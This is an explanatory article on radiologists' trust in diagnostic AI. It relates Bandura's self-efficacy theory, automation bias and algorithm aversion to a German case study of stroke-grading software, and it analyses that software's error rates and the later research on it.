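# Radiologists' trust in diagnostic AI: how self-efficacy shapes the response to outputs that confirm or contradict a reading

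## How diagnostic AI is used and what self-efficacy means

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from medical images, mainly X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Many of them now work with diagnostic AI, software that analyses the same image and returns a finding, a score, a marked region or a draft report. The radiologist remains responsible for the diagnosis, and so must decide how to respond when the output matches their own reading and when it does not. One influential account ties that decision to diagnostic self-efficacy, a clinician's belief in their ability to diagnose correctly across cases. The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the concept of self-efficacy in the 1970s to explain how people overcome phobias, but reading a scan differs from facing a phobia in ways that matter for the theory.

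### What the software returns, and when

When a patient may be having a stroke, the radiologist first judges whether one is happening now, because treatment cannot wait. An experienced radiologist may do this within seconds. The radiologist then takes longer to write a more detailed report on where the damage is, how far it extends, and how the images fit the patient's history.

AI output takes several forms in this work. A flag draws attention to a possible finding, such as a clot in the arteries of the lung. A score quantifies a finding. For example, one stroke system calculates the ASPECT score, which grades early damage on a CT scan from 0 to 10. A heat map colours the regions that the software classes as abnormal. Some systems only move suspicious scans up the queue of images waiting to be read, and others draft the report.

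Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, asked 18 radiologists at two hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland which tasks they would give to AI. Nine wanted it to draw attention to urgent or easily missed findings, and nine wanted it to check their work as a second reader. Seven wanted it to compare successive scans, and seven wanted it to measure organs or lesions. Only four mentioned report writing. All 18 had used AI before, so the counts come from an experienced and probably interested group.

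The output can arrive before, during or after the radiologist's own reading. When the software prioritises the queue, a radiologist who finds a case at the top of the list has learned something about it before opening the scan. Marks on the image appear during the reading. A second reader in the strict sense comes only after the radiologist has reached a view. Most of the radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed wanted results instantly or already visible as they read. This is convenient, but it can make agreement between radiologist and software less informative. A confirming output agrees with the clinician's own assessment and a disconfirming output disagrees with it, so both definitions assume that the clinician has an independent assessment. If the software's answer is on the screen from the start, the radiologist's view may form around it, which psychologists call anchoring.

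How much weight a radiologist should give an output also depends on which errors the software tends to make. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, it flags 90 of the sick patients and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and wrongly flags the other 90. Half of its 180 flags are therefore wrong, but only 10 of its 820 clearances are. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people have the disease, the same software would correctly flag 9 people and wrongly flag 99.

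A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan that the AI has flagged is in a different position from one who sees a lesion on a scan that the AI has cleared, even though the same program's output contradicts both readings. The consequences of each error also matter. Three interviewees in the Dutch and Swiss study said they would accept some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the system caught findings that a person might miss.

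### Four combinations of right and wrong

When making a decision, a clinician can see whether the AI agrees with them but usually can't tell who is right. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four situations, based on whether the AI agrees with the clinician and whether its output is correct. The labels for these situations include I when the AI's output is correct and II when it is incorrect.

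| Situation | Clinician's first assessment | AI output | Desirable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation I | Correct | Correct | Keep the assessment |
| Confirmation II | Incorrect | Incorrect | Doubt both and look again, though nothing prompts it |
| Disconfirmation I | Incorrect | Correct | Change the assessment and accept the output |
| Disconfirmation II | Correct | Incorrect | Keep the assessment and discard the output |

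Jussupow and colleagues list no desirable behaviour for Confirmation II. They call it the worst case because the decision maker does not detect the problem. The response in the table above is what would have to happen for the patient to escape the error. Their explanation draws on research into how experienced people decide in real settings. Such people quickly and intuitively form a first picture of the situation. They keep it when further information fits, but conflicting information, such as a disagreement with the AI, can prompt slower and more careful reasoning. When the clinician and the software make the same mistake, there is no conflict, and the clinician becomes more confident and therefore less likely to search for more information. The error may come to light only through a later scan, an operation or the course of the illness.

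Suppose a radiologist working alone would be right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the software is also right about 900. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 810 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 180, and the radiologist is right in half of those. If instead both tend to miss the same faint lesions, so that both are wrong in 50 cases, they disagree in only 100, and the share of agreements that are wrong rises from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 18.

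In either version, a radiologist who never changes their mind diagnoses 900 patients correctly, and so does one who always defers to the software. Having two opinions improves on this only if the radiologist can tell Disconfirmation I from Disconfirmation II. A radiologist who could always do so would diagnose 990 patients correctly when the errors are unrelated, and 950 when they overlap.

Classifying AI outputs as either confirming or contradicting a reading oversimplifies radiologists' work. A radiologist often considers several possible diagnoses at once, and a single output can support one of them while counting against another.

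### Trust, reliance and beliefs about oneself

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to the AI's errors because one expects it to perform well. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Either can occur without the other. Two of the radiologists in the study by Chupetlovska and colleagues said that even very high accuracy would not persuade them to use a program that slowed them down much; one gave ten minutes per scan as an example. They could trust such a program and still not rely on it. Under time pressure, a doctor may also accept an output they doubt because checking it would take too long. A survey about trust therefore cannot establish how radiologists act on a given scan.

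Several of clinicians' beliefs and abilities are also easy to confuse with one another. Diagnostic confidence is how sure a clinician is of a particular patient's diagnosis, whereas diagnostic self-efficacy is a clinician's belief in their ability to diagnose across cases. A senior neuroradiologist reading a blurred scan may have high self-efficacy but little confidence in the diagnosis, while a trainee who doubts their general ability may be quite certain about a large, obvious haemorrhage.

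Skill is how often the clinician is right. Researchers can measure it in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose correct diagnoses are known. Seniority and self-belief are imperfect indicators of skill.

Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. A radiologist who is right in 70 per cent of the cases where they claim to be 70 per cent sure is well calibrated, but may still be a mediocre reader. An excellent reader who is right in 95 per cent of cases but feels only 70 per cent sure is poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated reader's confidence may not help resolve disagreements with AI. If a reader is right on 90 per cent of scans and reports 90 per cent confidence on every one, their confidence matches their accuracy overall but does not show which scans they have misread. To help resolve disagreements, their confidence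 also has to be lower on those scans.

Self-efficacy about technology is a separate belief about one's ability to operate software and interpret its output. A radiologist may be confident in spotting early strokes but unsure what a coloured overlay represents. Measuring both beliefs therefore takes separate questions about diagnostic ability and computer skills.

### Bandura's theory

In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) wanted to explain why quite different treatments for phobias worked. He proposed that they all changed the patient's expectation of being able to cope. He distinguished this efficacy expectation from an outcome expectation, an estimate that a behaviour will lead to a certain result. A trainee may be convinced that a systematic search of the scan would reveal an early stroke (an outcome expectation) and still doubt that they can carry out the search (an efficacy expectation).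 According to Bandura, efficacy expectations influence whether people attempt a task, how much effort they put into it and how long they persist when it goes badly. He added that good performance also requires skill and an incentive.

Efficacy expectations vary in magnitude (how difficult a task the person feels able to do), generality (how far the belief spreads from one activity to others) and strength. Weak expectations are easily lost when experience contradicts them, whereas people with strong ones carry on. Bandura calls these contrary experiences "disconfirming experiences", which are not the same as disconfirming outputs. An AI output that contradicts a radiologist's reading counts against the radiologist's self-efficacy only if they come to believe that the software was right.

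Bandura names four sources from which people judge their own efficacy:

- Performance accomplishments carry the most weight, since they rest on personal experience of mastery. For a radiologist, an example would be an operation that bears out a difficult reading. Repeated failures lower self-efficacy, especially early on, but once repeated success has built a strong belief, an occasional failure does little damage.
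- Vicarious experience means seeing others succeed or fail. It is less dependable because it requires an inference from their abilities to one's own.
- Verbal persuasion, such as a supervisor's encouragement, produces beliefs that contrary experience can quickly undo.
- Physiological states provide information as well. People who feel tense and agitated expect to do worse than people who feel calm.

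Later research on education supports the ranking. *Unique effects and moderators of effects of sources on self-efficacy*, a meta-analysis covering science, technology and other subjects, found that performance accomplishments were the strongest influence in every subsample. The other three sources predicted self-efficacy only weakly once performance accomplishments were controlled for. Together, the four sources explained 37 per cent of the variation in self-efficacy outside science and technology and 22 per cent within it, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

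An AI output does not clearly belong to any one of the four sources of self-efficacy. A confirming output can feel like a success, although the software may have made the same mistake as the radiologist. It also resembles a colleague's approval, which would make it a form of persuasion and a fairly weak influence. According to Bandura, success raises self-efficacy more when people credit their own skill than when they credit outside help, and the more help they have, the more likely they are to credit it. A radiologist who thinks the software found the lesion should therefore gain little belief in their own ability from the case. In treating phobias, Bandura recommended using aids at first, then removing them and letting patients succeed alone. Two of the radiologists interviewed in the Netherlands and Switzerland had a similar concern about trainees who always work with AI, which one of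 them compared to learning to drive only in automatic cars.

The best evidence that self-efficacy affects behaviour comes from experiments that Bandura (1982) reviews in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*. He and his colleagues raised the self-efficacy of people with phobias to a preassigned low, medium or high level by leading them through increasingly threatening tasks. Participants raised to a higher level then managed to do more, and so did the same participants when the researchers raised their level further. Participants judged themselves capable of more than, as much as or less than they had already done, and these judgements predicted their next performance better than their past performance did.

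This result may not carry over to radiology. People with phobias who stay in the feared situation learn that it is safe, and the participants could see at once whether they had managed the task. A radiologist who persists in a wrong diagnosis does not discover the error by persisting, and may never learn how the case turned out. Bandura stressed that accurate self-appraisal is valuable because acting on a misjudgement of one's abilities can do harm.

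In the 1982 article, Bandura also argues that some self-doubt encourages people to learn and prepare but gets in the way when they apply skills they already have. He cites research by Gavriel Salomon on children who thought highly of their ability to learn. They put much effort into teaching material they considered difficult and learned well from it, but they put in less effort and learned poorly when they believed the material was easy. Similarly, a confident expert might study hard cases closely but give too little attention to a deceptive scan that looks routine. A result about children and teaching media is not evidence about diagnosis, but it does suggest that high self-efficacy need not have the same effect on every case.

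Bandura measured self-efficacy by giving people a series of tasks of graded difficulty and asking which ones they could do and how certain they were, rather than using a single general questionnaire. A diagnostic version would run from an unmistakable haemorrhage to the faintest early stroke. Asking someone only how good a diagnostician they consider themselves to be is a much cruder measure.

### Bias, neglect, aversion and appreciation

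Researchers on automated advice use several terms with overlapping but distinct meanings. Automation bias is following an automated output when other available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Jussupow and colleagues cite an early example, a 2004 mammography study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer output in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. Automation neglect is the opposite error, giving an output less weight than its accuracy warrants.

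Both terms require a standard for how much weight to give the software's output. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A wrong reading does not by itself prove bias, because following the software is reasonable when the image is ambiguous and the software is usually right about such images.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced one cause of it in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group first saw the model's results on 15 applicants, another saw their own results, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants then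 chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars.

The model outperformed people in all five studies. Participants who had watched it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were still less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

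In the fourth study, the human alternative was another participant, and the effect still appeared. People can therefore turn away from an algorithm that has erred whether or not they believe in their own ability. A radiologist who stops using a system after some conspicuous mistakes may have high self-efficacy, or may be reacting to the mistakes as these participants did.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimating something about a visual stimulus and forecasting the popularity of songs. The two findings are compatible, since Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be willing to trust an algorithm until they had seen it err. In a footnote, Logg and colleagues complain that other writers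 have cited an influential paper on the effect of seeing algorithms err as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general.

For radiology, the exceptions Logg and colleagues report are more relevant than the main result. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is close to a radiologist's position. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a similar result from 1986, in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on a forecasting formula and performed worse. None of this involved medical images, and expertise is not the same as self-efficacy, but the results give a reason to doubt that experienced people reject only bad advice.

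### What high self-efficacy might do

The theory suggests that radiologists with high self-efficacy may hold to their own readings when the software disagrees. This would protect them from wrong advice when their reading is correct (Disconfirmation II), but it would also lead them to reject correct advice when their reading is wrong (Disconfirmation I). Bandura's observation that strong expectations survive contrary experience fits both effects. They may well occur together, in which case the net effect depends on how good the software is.

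A small calculation makes this concrete. Let *k* be the share of cases in which the radiologist keeps a correct reading against wrong output, and *s* the share in which they switch from a wrong reading to correct output. Assume that agreement never changes their mind, that errors are unrelated, and that alone they would be right about 900 of 1,000 patients. With software that is right about 950:

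correct diagnoses = 855 + 45*k* + 95*s*

The 855 are the cases in which both are right. Whether higher self-efficacy improves the total depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose that at moderate self-efficacy *k* and *s* are both 0.6, and that higher self-efficacy raises *k* to 0.8 and lowers *s* to 0.4. The total falls from 939 to 929. With weaker software that is right about only 800 patients, the formula becomes 720 + 180*k* + 80*s*, and the same change raises the total from 876 to 896.

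To test the predictions, researchers need to know which outputs were right and observe *k* and *s* separately. Usage records don't provide this information, and neither does the observation that radiologists in one German hospital came to use a stroke system intensively, leave it to junior colleagues or abandon it. Measuring confidence case by case would also help, because self-efficacy is a general belief and on its own pushes the radiologist in the same direction in every disagreement. To raise *k* and *s* together, a radiologist has to become less sure in the particular cases they have misread.

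## A case study of stroke AI in a German hospital

The theory that self-efficacy shapes a radiologist's response to diagnostic AI comes from a study of a single radiology department. In *Radiologists’ Usage of Diagnostic AI Systems*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) studied a German university hospital that had used stroke-grading software for almost two years. Although the radiologists worked with the same program on similar patients, some consulted it in every stroke case, some thought it useful only for their juniors, and some wanted the hospital to remove it.

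The three researchers already knew something about single decisions from experiments that Jussupow and colleagues published in 2021, in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They wanted the case study to show how a habit forms over many such decisions.

### The visit and the interviews

One of the authors and a research assistant spent two days in the department in autumn 2017. They watched radiologists at work and interviewed 14 of them for 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees ranged from assistant physicians, the grade below senior physician, to chief physicians. Each radiologist referred the researchers to the next. The researchers also interviewed the company that made the software and collected publications about it.

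During the interviews, the radiologists demonstrated the software on a recent case. All of them brought up times it had agreed with them, and the interviewers then asked about disagreements. Only eight described a specific patient. Those stories were mostly about disagreements in which the software had been wrong, while the general descriptions were mostly about agreement. Jussupow and colleagues suspect that hindsight and the wish to look competent made radiologists less likely to mention disagreements that had changed their minds. If so, the interviews underrepresent the cases in which the software was most useful.

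The researchers recruited people with different amounts of experience to cover a range of self-efficacy. Each interviewee answered three survey items on diagnostic self-efficacy and questions about their experience and work. The two researchers who had been at the hospital then independently rated each person's self-efficacy as low, medium or high. A third researcher checked the ratings and helped settle the one disagreement.

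The researchers' self-efficacy ratings could differ from the survey scores. They rated Participant 13, an assistant physician, as low in self-efficacy despite a score of 7 out of 10. The participant had explained the score by comparison with other assistant physicians, whose skills they thought poor, had mentioned being young in the job, and was pessimistic about the quality of diagnoses in general. Overruling the score was arguably reasonable, since a 7 means little if the comparison is with weak colleagues. But being young is not a belief about one's ability, and someone can be pessimistic about diagnosis in general without doubting themselves. The ratings measured seniority to the extent that such remarks influenced them.

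### What the software returned

The software calculated the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT (ASPECT) score. *Validation of automated Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS) software* explains that a reader judges whether each of ten brain regions shows acute stroke damage. The score starts at 10 and loses a point for every damaged region, so 10 means no visible damage and 0 means damage in all ten.

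The case study describes the scale the wrong way round, with 10 standing for an acute stroke that affects every area. Participant 12's account contradicts this. They reported that when they saw nothing critical on the scan and the software returned 10 out of 10, they only went over the images quickly to check for a mismatch. That is sensible if 10 means normal, but on the scale as described, participant 12 would be skimming the scans of the patients with the worst strokes. The error does not affect how the researchers sorted the radiologists, but readers who rely on the article's description would take this answer to mean the opposite.

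Besides the score, the software produced a coloured version of the scan showing the areas it classed as damaged. Most radiologists used only the plain CT images to make the urgent first judgement of whether the patient was having a stroke. Several said that even the software's quick analysis took too long at that stage. Radiologists mainly used the software later, when writing the detailed report. The hospital is therefore a good place to study agreement and disagreement, because most radiologists had formed a view before they saw the output. However, they differed in whether they looked first at the scan, the score or the coloured image, and some also used the score in the urgent judgement.

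### Three ways of making sense of the output

Sensemaking is how people interpret surprising or unclear events and revise their understanding. Organisational researchers use the concept to explain how employees react to a reorganisation, a threat to their professional identity or a new computer system. On this view, people work out what a new technology is good for while using it, and their conclusions affect how they use it next. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl adopted the theory only during their analysis, because it fitted what they had heard. They took from it three activities that earlier researchers had described in other settings, such as the introduction of company-wide software.

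Sensedemanding means seeking and processing information to reduce uncertainty. The radiologists who did this had low or medium self-efficacy, and they felt more confident in a diagnosis when the software agreed with them. Participant 13 valued having a second opinion when working at four in the morning after an hour's sleep. Others said the software's agreement helped them settle borderline grades of severity, or justify an assessment to colleagues and sometimes to patients.

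When the software disagreed with them, these radiologists re-examined both their own reasoning and its output. They learned its typical mistakes, such as classing an old stroke as a new one, and double-checked its output for areas with certain grey values that were known to mislead it. Participant 10 would not simply copy the score into the report, saying "I have to understand what the system says". Participant 8 considered the score together with other evidence, which could include scans of blood flow and of the arteries. These radiologists came to use the software in all their stroke cases, which the researchers call intensifying usage, but none of them based a diagnosis mainly on it.

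Sensegiving means trying to influence how other people interpret a situation. The researchers saw it in radiologists with medium or high self-efficacy. When the software agreed with them, these radiologists considered it to have passed a test, and some spoke half-jokingly of a contest with the machine. When it disagreed with them during the urgent first assessment, they rejected its output without looking into it, because they assumed that such cases were rare and must be software errors. A chief physician, participant 3, said of the system, "I don't allow it to influence my decision", but thought it could nudge a first-year doctor in the right direction. The researchers call this deflecting usage, because these radiologists directed the software towards less experienced colleagues and warned them about its typical errors.

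Sensebreaking, the attempt to destroy an accepted meaning so that people will think differently, occurred mostly among radiologists with high self-efficacy. They paid little or no attention when the software's output matched their reading. When it contradicted them, they were irritated and pointed to the software's past mistakes, even when confronted with their own department's measurements of its accuracy. Participant 6, an assistant physician with seven years in radiology, saw no need for feedback from "a software of which I think it is rarely right". These radiologists followed the abandoning pattern, in which they stopped using the system or did the bare minimum with it, left its scores out of their reports and suggested removing it.

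| Sensemaking activity | Response to a confirming output | Response to a disconfirming output | Usage pattern | Rated self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensedemanding | Gains confidence in the diagnosis | Checks own reading and the software for mistakes | Intensifying | Low to medium |
| Sensegiving | Treats it as a test the software has passed | Rejects it quickly | Deflecting | Medium to high |
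| Sensebreaking | Pays little or no attention | Rejects it and cites earlier errors | Abandoning | Mostly high |

Self-efficacy does not determine which pattern a radiologist follows. A radiologist with medium self-efficacy might intensify or deflect, and one with high self-efficacy might deflect or abandon. Self-efficacy therefore cannot explain why one confident radiologist recommends the software to juniors and another campaigns against it.

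Deflecting and abandoning have much the same effect on the radiologist's own patients. By their own account, radiologists in both groups kept their reading whenever the software disagreed. If they do, they keep every correct reading against wrong advice (*k* = 1) and never switch from a wrong reading to correct advice (*s* = 0), so their diagnoses are the same as they would be without the software. The two patterns differ in their effect on other people, because a trainee whose chief recommends the program will use it more than one whose supervisor calls it useless.

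### The six propositions

From these observations Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl derived six propositions for later researchers to test. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- P1: The lower a radiologist's diagnostic self-efficacy, the more likely they are to engage in sensedemanding.
- P2: Over time, sensedemanding makes radiologists use the AI more intensively and raises their diagnostic self-efficacy.
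- P3: The higher a radiologist's diagnostic self-efficacy, the more likely they are to engage in sensegiving.
- P4: Over time, radiologists who engage in sensegiving gain no self-efficacy from the AI, and they pass its use on to less experienced colleagues.
- P5: Sensebreaking is more likely at high diagnostic self-efficacy than at low or medium levels.
- P6: Over time, radiologists who engage in sensebreaking gain no self-efficacy from the AI and stop using it.

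P1, P3 and P5 are about who responds in which way, and the other three are about what happens afterwards. According to P2, sensedemanding raises self-efficacy, and according to P1, people with higher self-efficacy are less likely to engage in it. An assistant physician who gains confidence from the software should therefore gradually lose the motive for consulting it closely, and might eventually recommend it to newer assistants. But according to P2, usage also intensifies over time. Both can be true if usage first rises and later falls, though the propositions don't specify when the decline would begin. According to the paper, however, radiologists can move from one activity to another, possibly because of software errors or promotion to a new role.

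P2 also fits poorly with Bandura's view that people gain less self-efficacy from a success they credit to outside help. A tired assistant who feels surer because the software agrees has become more confident in one diagnosis, but not necessarily in their own ability.

P4 is doubtful for a different reason. Some radiologists who engaged in sensegiving compared their performance with the software's, and frequent agreement strengthened their feeling that they had nothing to learn from it. Radiologists who believe they outperform the software might well come to think more highly of their own ability. The paper infers that their self-efficacy stays the same from the fact that they did not let the software influence their decisions. But advice can affect a person's opinion of their own ability without changing any diagnosis.

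### Self-efficacy or experience

The researchers drew their self-efficacy ratings, descriptions of sensemaking and classification of usage largely from the same conversations. A radiologist who tells an interviewer that they have seen hundreds of strokes and don't need help gives evidence of both high self-efficacy and low usage, so an association between the two is partly built into the method. Observing the radiologists at work reduces this problem somewhat, but two days is too short to establish how 14 people respond to disagreement.

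Sensemaking and usage are linked even more closely. One senior physician explained the software's typical mistakes at length, then said that he tested the program but did not let disagreement with it affect his judgement. The researchers interpreted the explanation as sensegiving and the rest of what he said as describing the deflecting usage that resulted. That interpretation is reasonable, but it does not show that the sensegiving caused the usage, because nobody measured sensegiving separately and then checked what usage followed.

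The researchers had also read earlier research on confidence before they arrived and designed the interviews with it in mind. During the analysis, they concluded that self-efficacy explained usage patterns better than confidence in single diagnoses did. That is a proper use of exploratory research, but the data that suggested the theory can't also be used to test it. Fourteen people spread over three levels of self-efficacy and three usage patterns average fewer than two per combination, so moving a couple of people to another level could change the apparent link between self-efficacy and usage.

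Experience is the most obvious alternative explanation. Senior radiologists have usually read more scans, tend to believe in their ability, and need a second opinion less. They also teach, which gives them a reason to talk about what the software can do for juniors. Formal rank does not fit this explanation perfectly, since participant 6 abandoned the system while still an assistant physician. But this participant had spent most of seven years in neuroradiology and gave that experience as the reason for not needing the software. To separate the effect of experience from that of self-efficacy, researchers would have to compare experienced radiologists who doubt themselves with confident beginners.

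Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl argue that the software's mistakes alone cannot explain the differences, because everyone used the same system on very similar tasks and so saw similar errors. This counts somewhat against the idea that people simply turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. But radiologists of different skill who see the same errors will still differ in how often they disagree with the software and how often it is right when they do. Suppose the software is right about 90 per cent of patients and its errors are unrelated to the reader's. A trainee who is right about 80 per cent will disagree with it in 26 of 100 cases on average, and the software will be right in 18 of those, or 69 per cent. An expert who is right about 95 per cent will disagree with it in 14 of 100 cases on average, and the software will be right in 4.5 of those, or 32 per cent.

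Using the same software, the trainee correctly learns from experience that a disagreement usually means they made a mistake, while the expert correctly learns that it usually means the software did. The expert might also have high self-efficacy, but skill alone would be enough to produce this pattern. The expert would still lose something by rejecting every disagreement unread, because about a third of them would be worth a second look.

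### Change over time and the quality of the diagnoses

Two of the patterns, intensifying and abandoning, are named after changes, and P2, P4 and P6 begin with "over time". But the researchers visited only once, almost two years after the hospital introduced the software. They saw how people used it then and relied on people's memories for the earlier period. Those who had come to dislike the software may have remembered its early mistakes better than its early successes.

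The order of events is hard to reconstruct, as one physician's recollection shows. This senior physician, from the group that abandoned the software, was convinced of its accuracy when it arrived but gradually grew disappointed and came to think it was not sensitive enough. If the physician's self-efficacy was already high at the start, it did not prevent the initial trust, so something else must have changed for that trust to fade. Disappointment with errors is the more likely cause, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

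Nobody compared the radiologists' final diagnoses with the truth. The paper acknowledges that it is therefore unknown which kind of sensemaking leads to better decisions, or whether radiologists who ignored the software were more accurate than those who used it. The intensifying group's careful checking was not necessarily good practice, because a radiologist who checks every disagreement may still be persuaded by wrong advice. The abandoning group's irritation was not necessarily stubbornness either, because a radiologist may be good enough to lose little by ignoring the software.

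The study covers one hospital and one program, and the researchers do not know how common the three patterns are elsewhere or whether other settings would produce different ones. They acknowledge that sorting every output into confirming or disconfirming was a simplification. They recommend field experiments that record decisions as radiologists make them.

### How often the software was wrong

Another limitation that the authors mention is that they did not separate disagreements in which the software raised a false alarm from those in which it missed damage. They give the software's specificity as 90 to 95 per cent and its sensitivity as around 50 per cent, and infer that false positives were its most frequent errors. This does not follow from the two figures alone. If *p* is the share of assessed units that are really damaged, false positives outnumber misses only when

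(1 − *p*)(1 − specificity) > *p*(1 − sensitivity)

With a sensitivity of 50 per cent, this requires *p* to be below about 17 per cent if the specificity is 90 per cent, and below about 9 per cent if it is 95 per cent. Whether *p* was that low depends on the units. If they are patients, the claim is doubtful, because many of the people scanned in a stroke service do have a stroke. If they are regions of the brain, it is more plausible, because most regions are healthy even in a stroke patient.

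The figures refer to brain regions and come from a 2016 evaluation of e-ASPECTS, a commercial program that calculates the score. The evaluators took CT scans of 34 stroke patients and judged ten regions on each side of the brain, 680 regions in all. MRI scans made within two hours of the CT showed which regions were damaged. The software's sensitivity was 46 per cent and its specificity 94 per cent. At those values, false positives outnumber misses only if fewer than about 10 per cent of regions are damaged, or fewer than two of the 20 per patient.

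Stroke patients are close to that line. In a second evaluation of the same program, with 132 patients, the median score on follow-up scans was 8, so a typical patient had two damaged regions. At one of the program's settings, sensitivity was 44 per cent, specificity 93 per cent and accuracy 87 per cent. These figures imply that about 12 per cent of the regions were damaged, and that the program made roughly seven misses and six false alarms per 100 regions.

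The German hospital also scanned patients who turned out not to have had a stroke. These patients have no acute damage in any region, so every error on their scans is a false positive. With enough such patients, false positives would be the most frequent error after all. The paper's claim may therefore be right for this hospital, but showing that would require knowing the mix of patients. The interviewees mentioned both kinds of error. Some had seen the software class an old stroke as new, and participant 10 had also seen it miss a new one.

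The results are different again for whole scans. In *External Validation of e‐ASPECTS Software for Interpreting Brain CT in Stroke*, the program detected signs of a stroke caused by a blocked artery with a sensitivity of 68 per cent and a specificity of 74 per cent, compared with 58 and 95 per cent for experts. Of its 3,708 results, 71 per cent were correct and 12 per cent were false positives, so about 17 per cent must have been misses. For bleeding in the brain, false positives were more common than misses (14 per cent of scans against 1 per cent), so the software does not consistently make one type of error more often than the other.

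These numbers make the decision of the radiologists who abandoned the software look more reasonable. The case study contrasts their complaints with a clinical study at the hospital that had found the software about 90 per cent accurate. If that accuracy was also measured by region, it is less impressive than it sounds, because when 12 per cent of regions are damaged, a program that called every region healthy would be right 88 per cent of the time. The senior physician had reason to find the software not sensitive enough, since it missed more than half of the damaged regions in the 2016 evaluation.

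Human readers missed many of them too. In that evaluation the software was more sensitive than all three trainees and one of the three experts, and did not differ reliably from the other two experts. Early stroke damage is hard to see on plain CT, and other software also misses much of it. In *Validation of automated Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS) software*, a different program found between 41 and 57 per cent of damaged regions in 355 test patients, at a specificity of 89 per cent. Participant 6's belief that the system was rarely right is therefore hard to defend when the system is compared with human readers.

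Given the same figures, participant 12's shortcut is riskier. If the software misses a single damaged region about half the time, a score of 10 is weak evidence that the region is healthy. If the radiologist has missed the same faint change, the two readings agree and nothing prompts a closer look. The further scans in the hospital's routine and participant 12's quick check for a mismatch offer some protection.

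### Later research on the propositions

No study published by October 2026 appears to have tested the six propositions directly, by measuring radiologists' diagnostic self-efficacy before the software arrives and then recording how each of them responds to it. Some later writers have instead treated the case study as evidence of a benefit. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, quotes the case study's passage on how agreement with the software bolstered radiologists' confidence and lists this among the benefits of diagnostic AI, although more confidence is a benefit only when the diagnosis is right.

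In a later study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions with AI support. When a dermatologist's own classification was wrong and the AI's was right, the dermatologist relied on the AI in 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept to their own classification in 487 of 569 cases (86 per cent). These figures correspond to *s* and *k*. The dermatologists averaged 15 years of experience, and those with more experience relied on the AI less. This agrees with the pattern in the German hospital, but it supports an explanation based on experience at least as well as one based on self-efficacy. Küper and colleagues asked about confidence in particular decisions and did not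 measure diagnostic self-efficacy.

In a prescribing experiment, medical students followed AI advice much more readily than the dermatologists had. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), 120 medical students in China chose drugs for described patients, saw ChatGPT's recommendation and explanation, and then chose again. The student's first choice did not include the recommended drug in about 38 per cent of decisions, and in nine out of ten of these the student then adopted it. Experience may not be the reason for the difference from the dermatologists, because the tasks and the form of the advice were also very different.

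P2 has some support from a Swedish hospital. The staff quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* believed that AI had sharpened junior radiologists' skills by drawing attention to subtle patterns. Their impression is not evidence of how well those juniors read a scan without the software. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* contains some evidence against P1. A radiologist with 18 years of experience would investigate any spot on a chest X-ray that the AI had flagged and they had not. This response is typical of sensedemanding, but one experienced reader does not refute a claim about likelihoods, and this reader may have had modest self-efficacy.

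In *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists*, self-efficacy means confidence in using AI, so the survey does not test propositions about confidence in diagnosing. Confidence in using AI may make a radiologist more willing to use the software, while confidence in diagnosing may make it seem unnecessary.

Testing the claims about change over time requires data from the same people over months or years. Since 2025, Jussupow has led a project on this called *Understanding the Role of Metacognitive Control in AI-Augmented Medical Diagnostic Decision-Making*, which is listed in the database of the German research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft. The project is about how people monitor and direct their own thinking when they work with AI advice, and how their strategies change with longer use. Hospital records can also cover long periods. *Human-AI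 Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) draws on twelve years of scans read by 389 radiologists, before and after their hospitals introduced AI. If researchers asked radiologists at such hospitals about their diagnostic self-efficacy before the software arrived, they could see whether the answers predict who later comes to rely on it and who stops using it.

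## Other interviews, workplace observation and surveys

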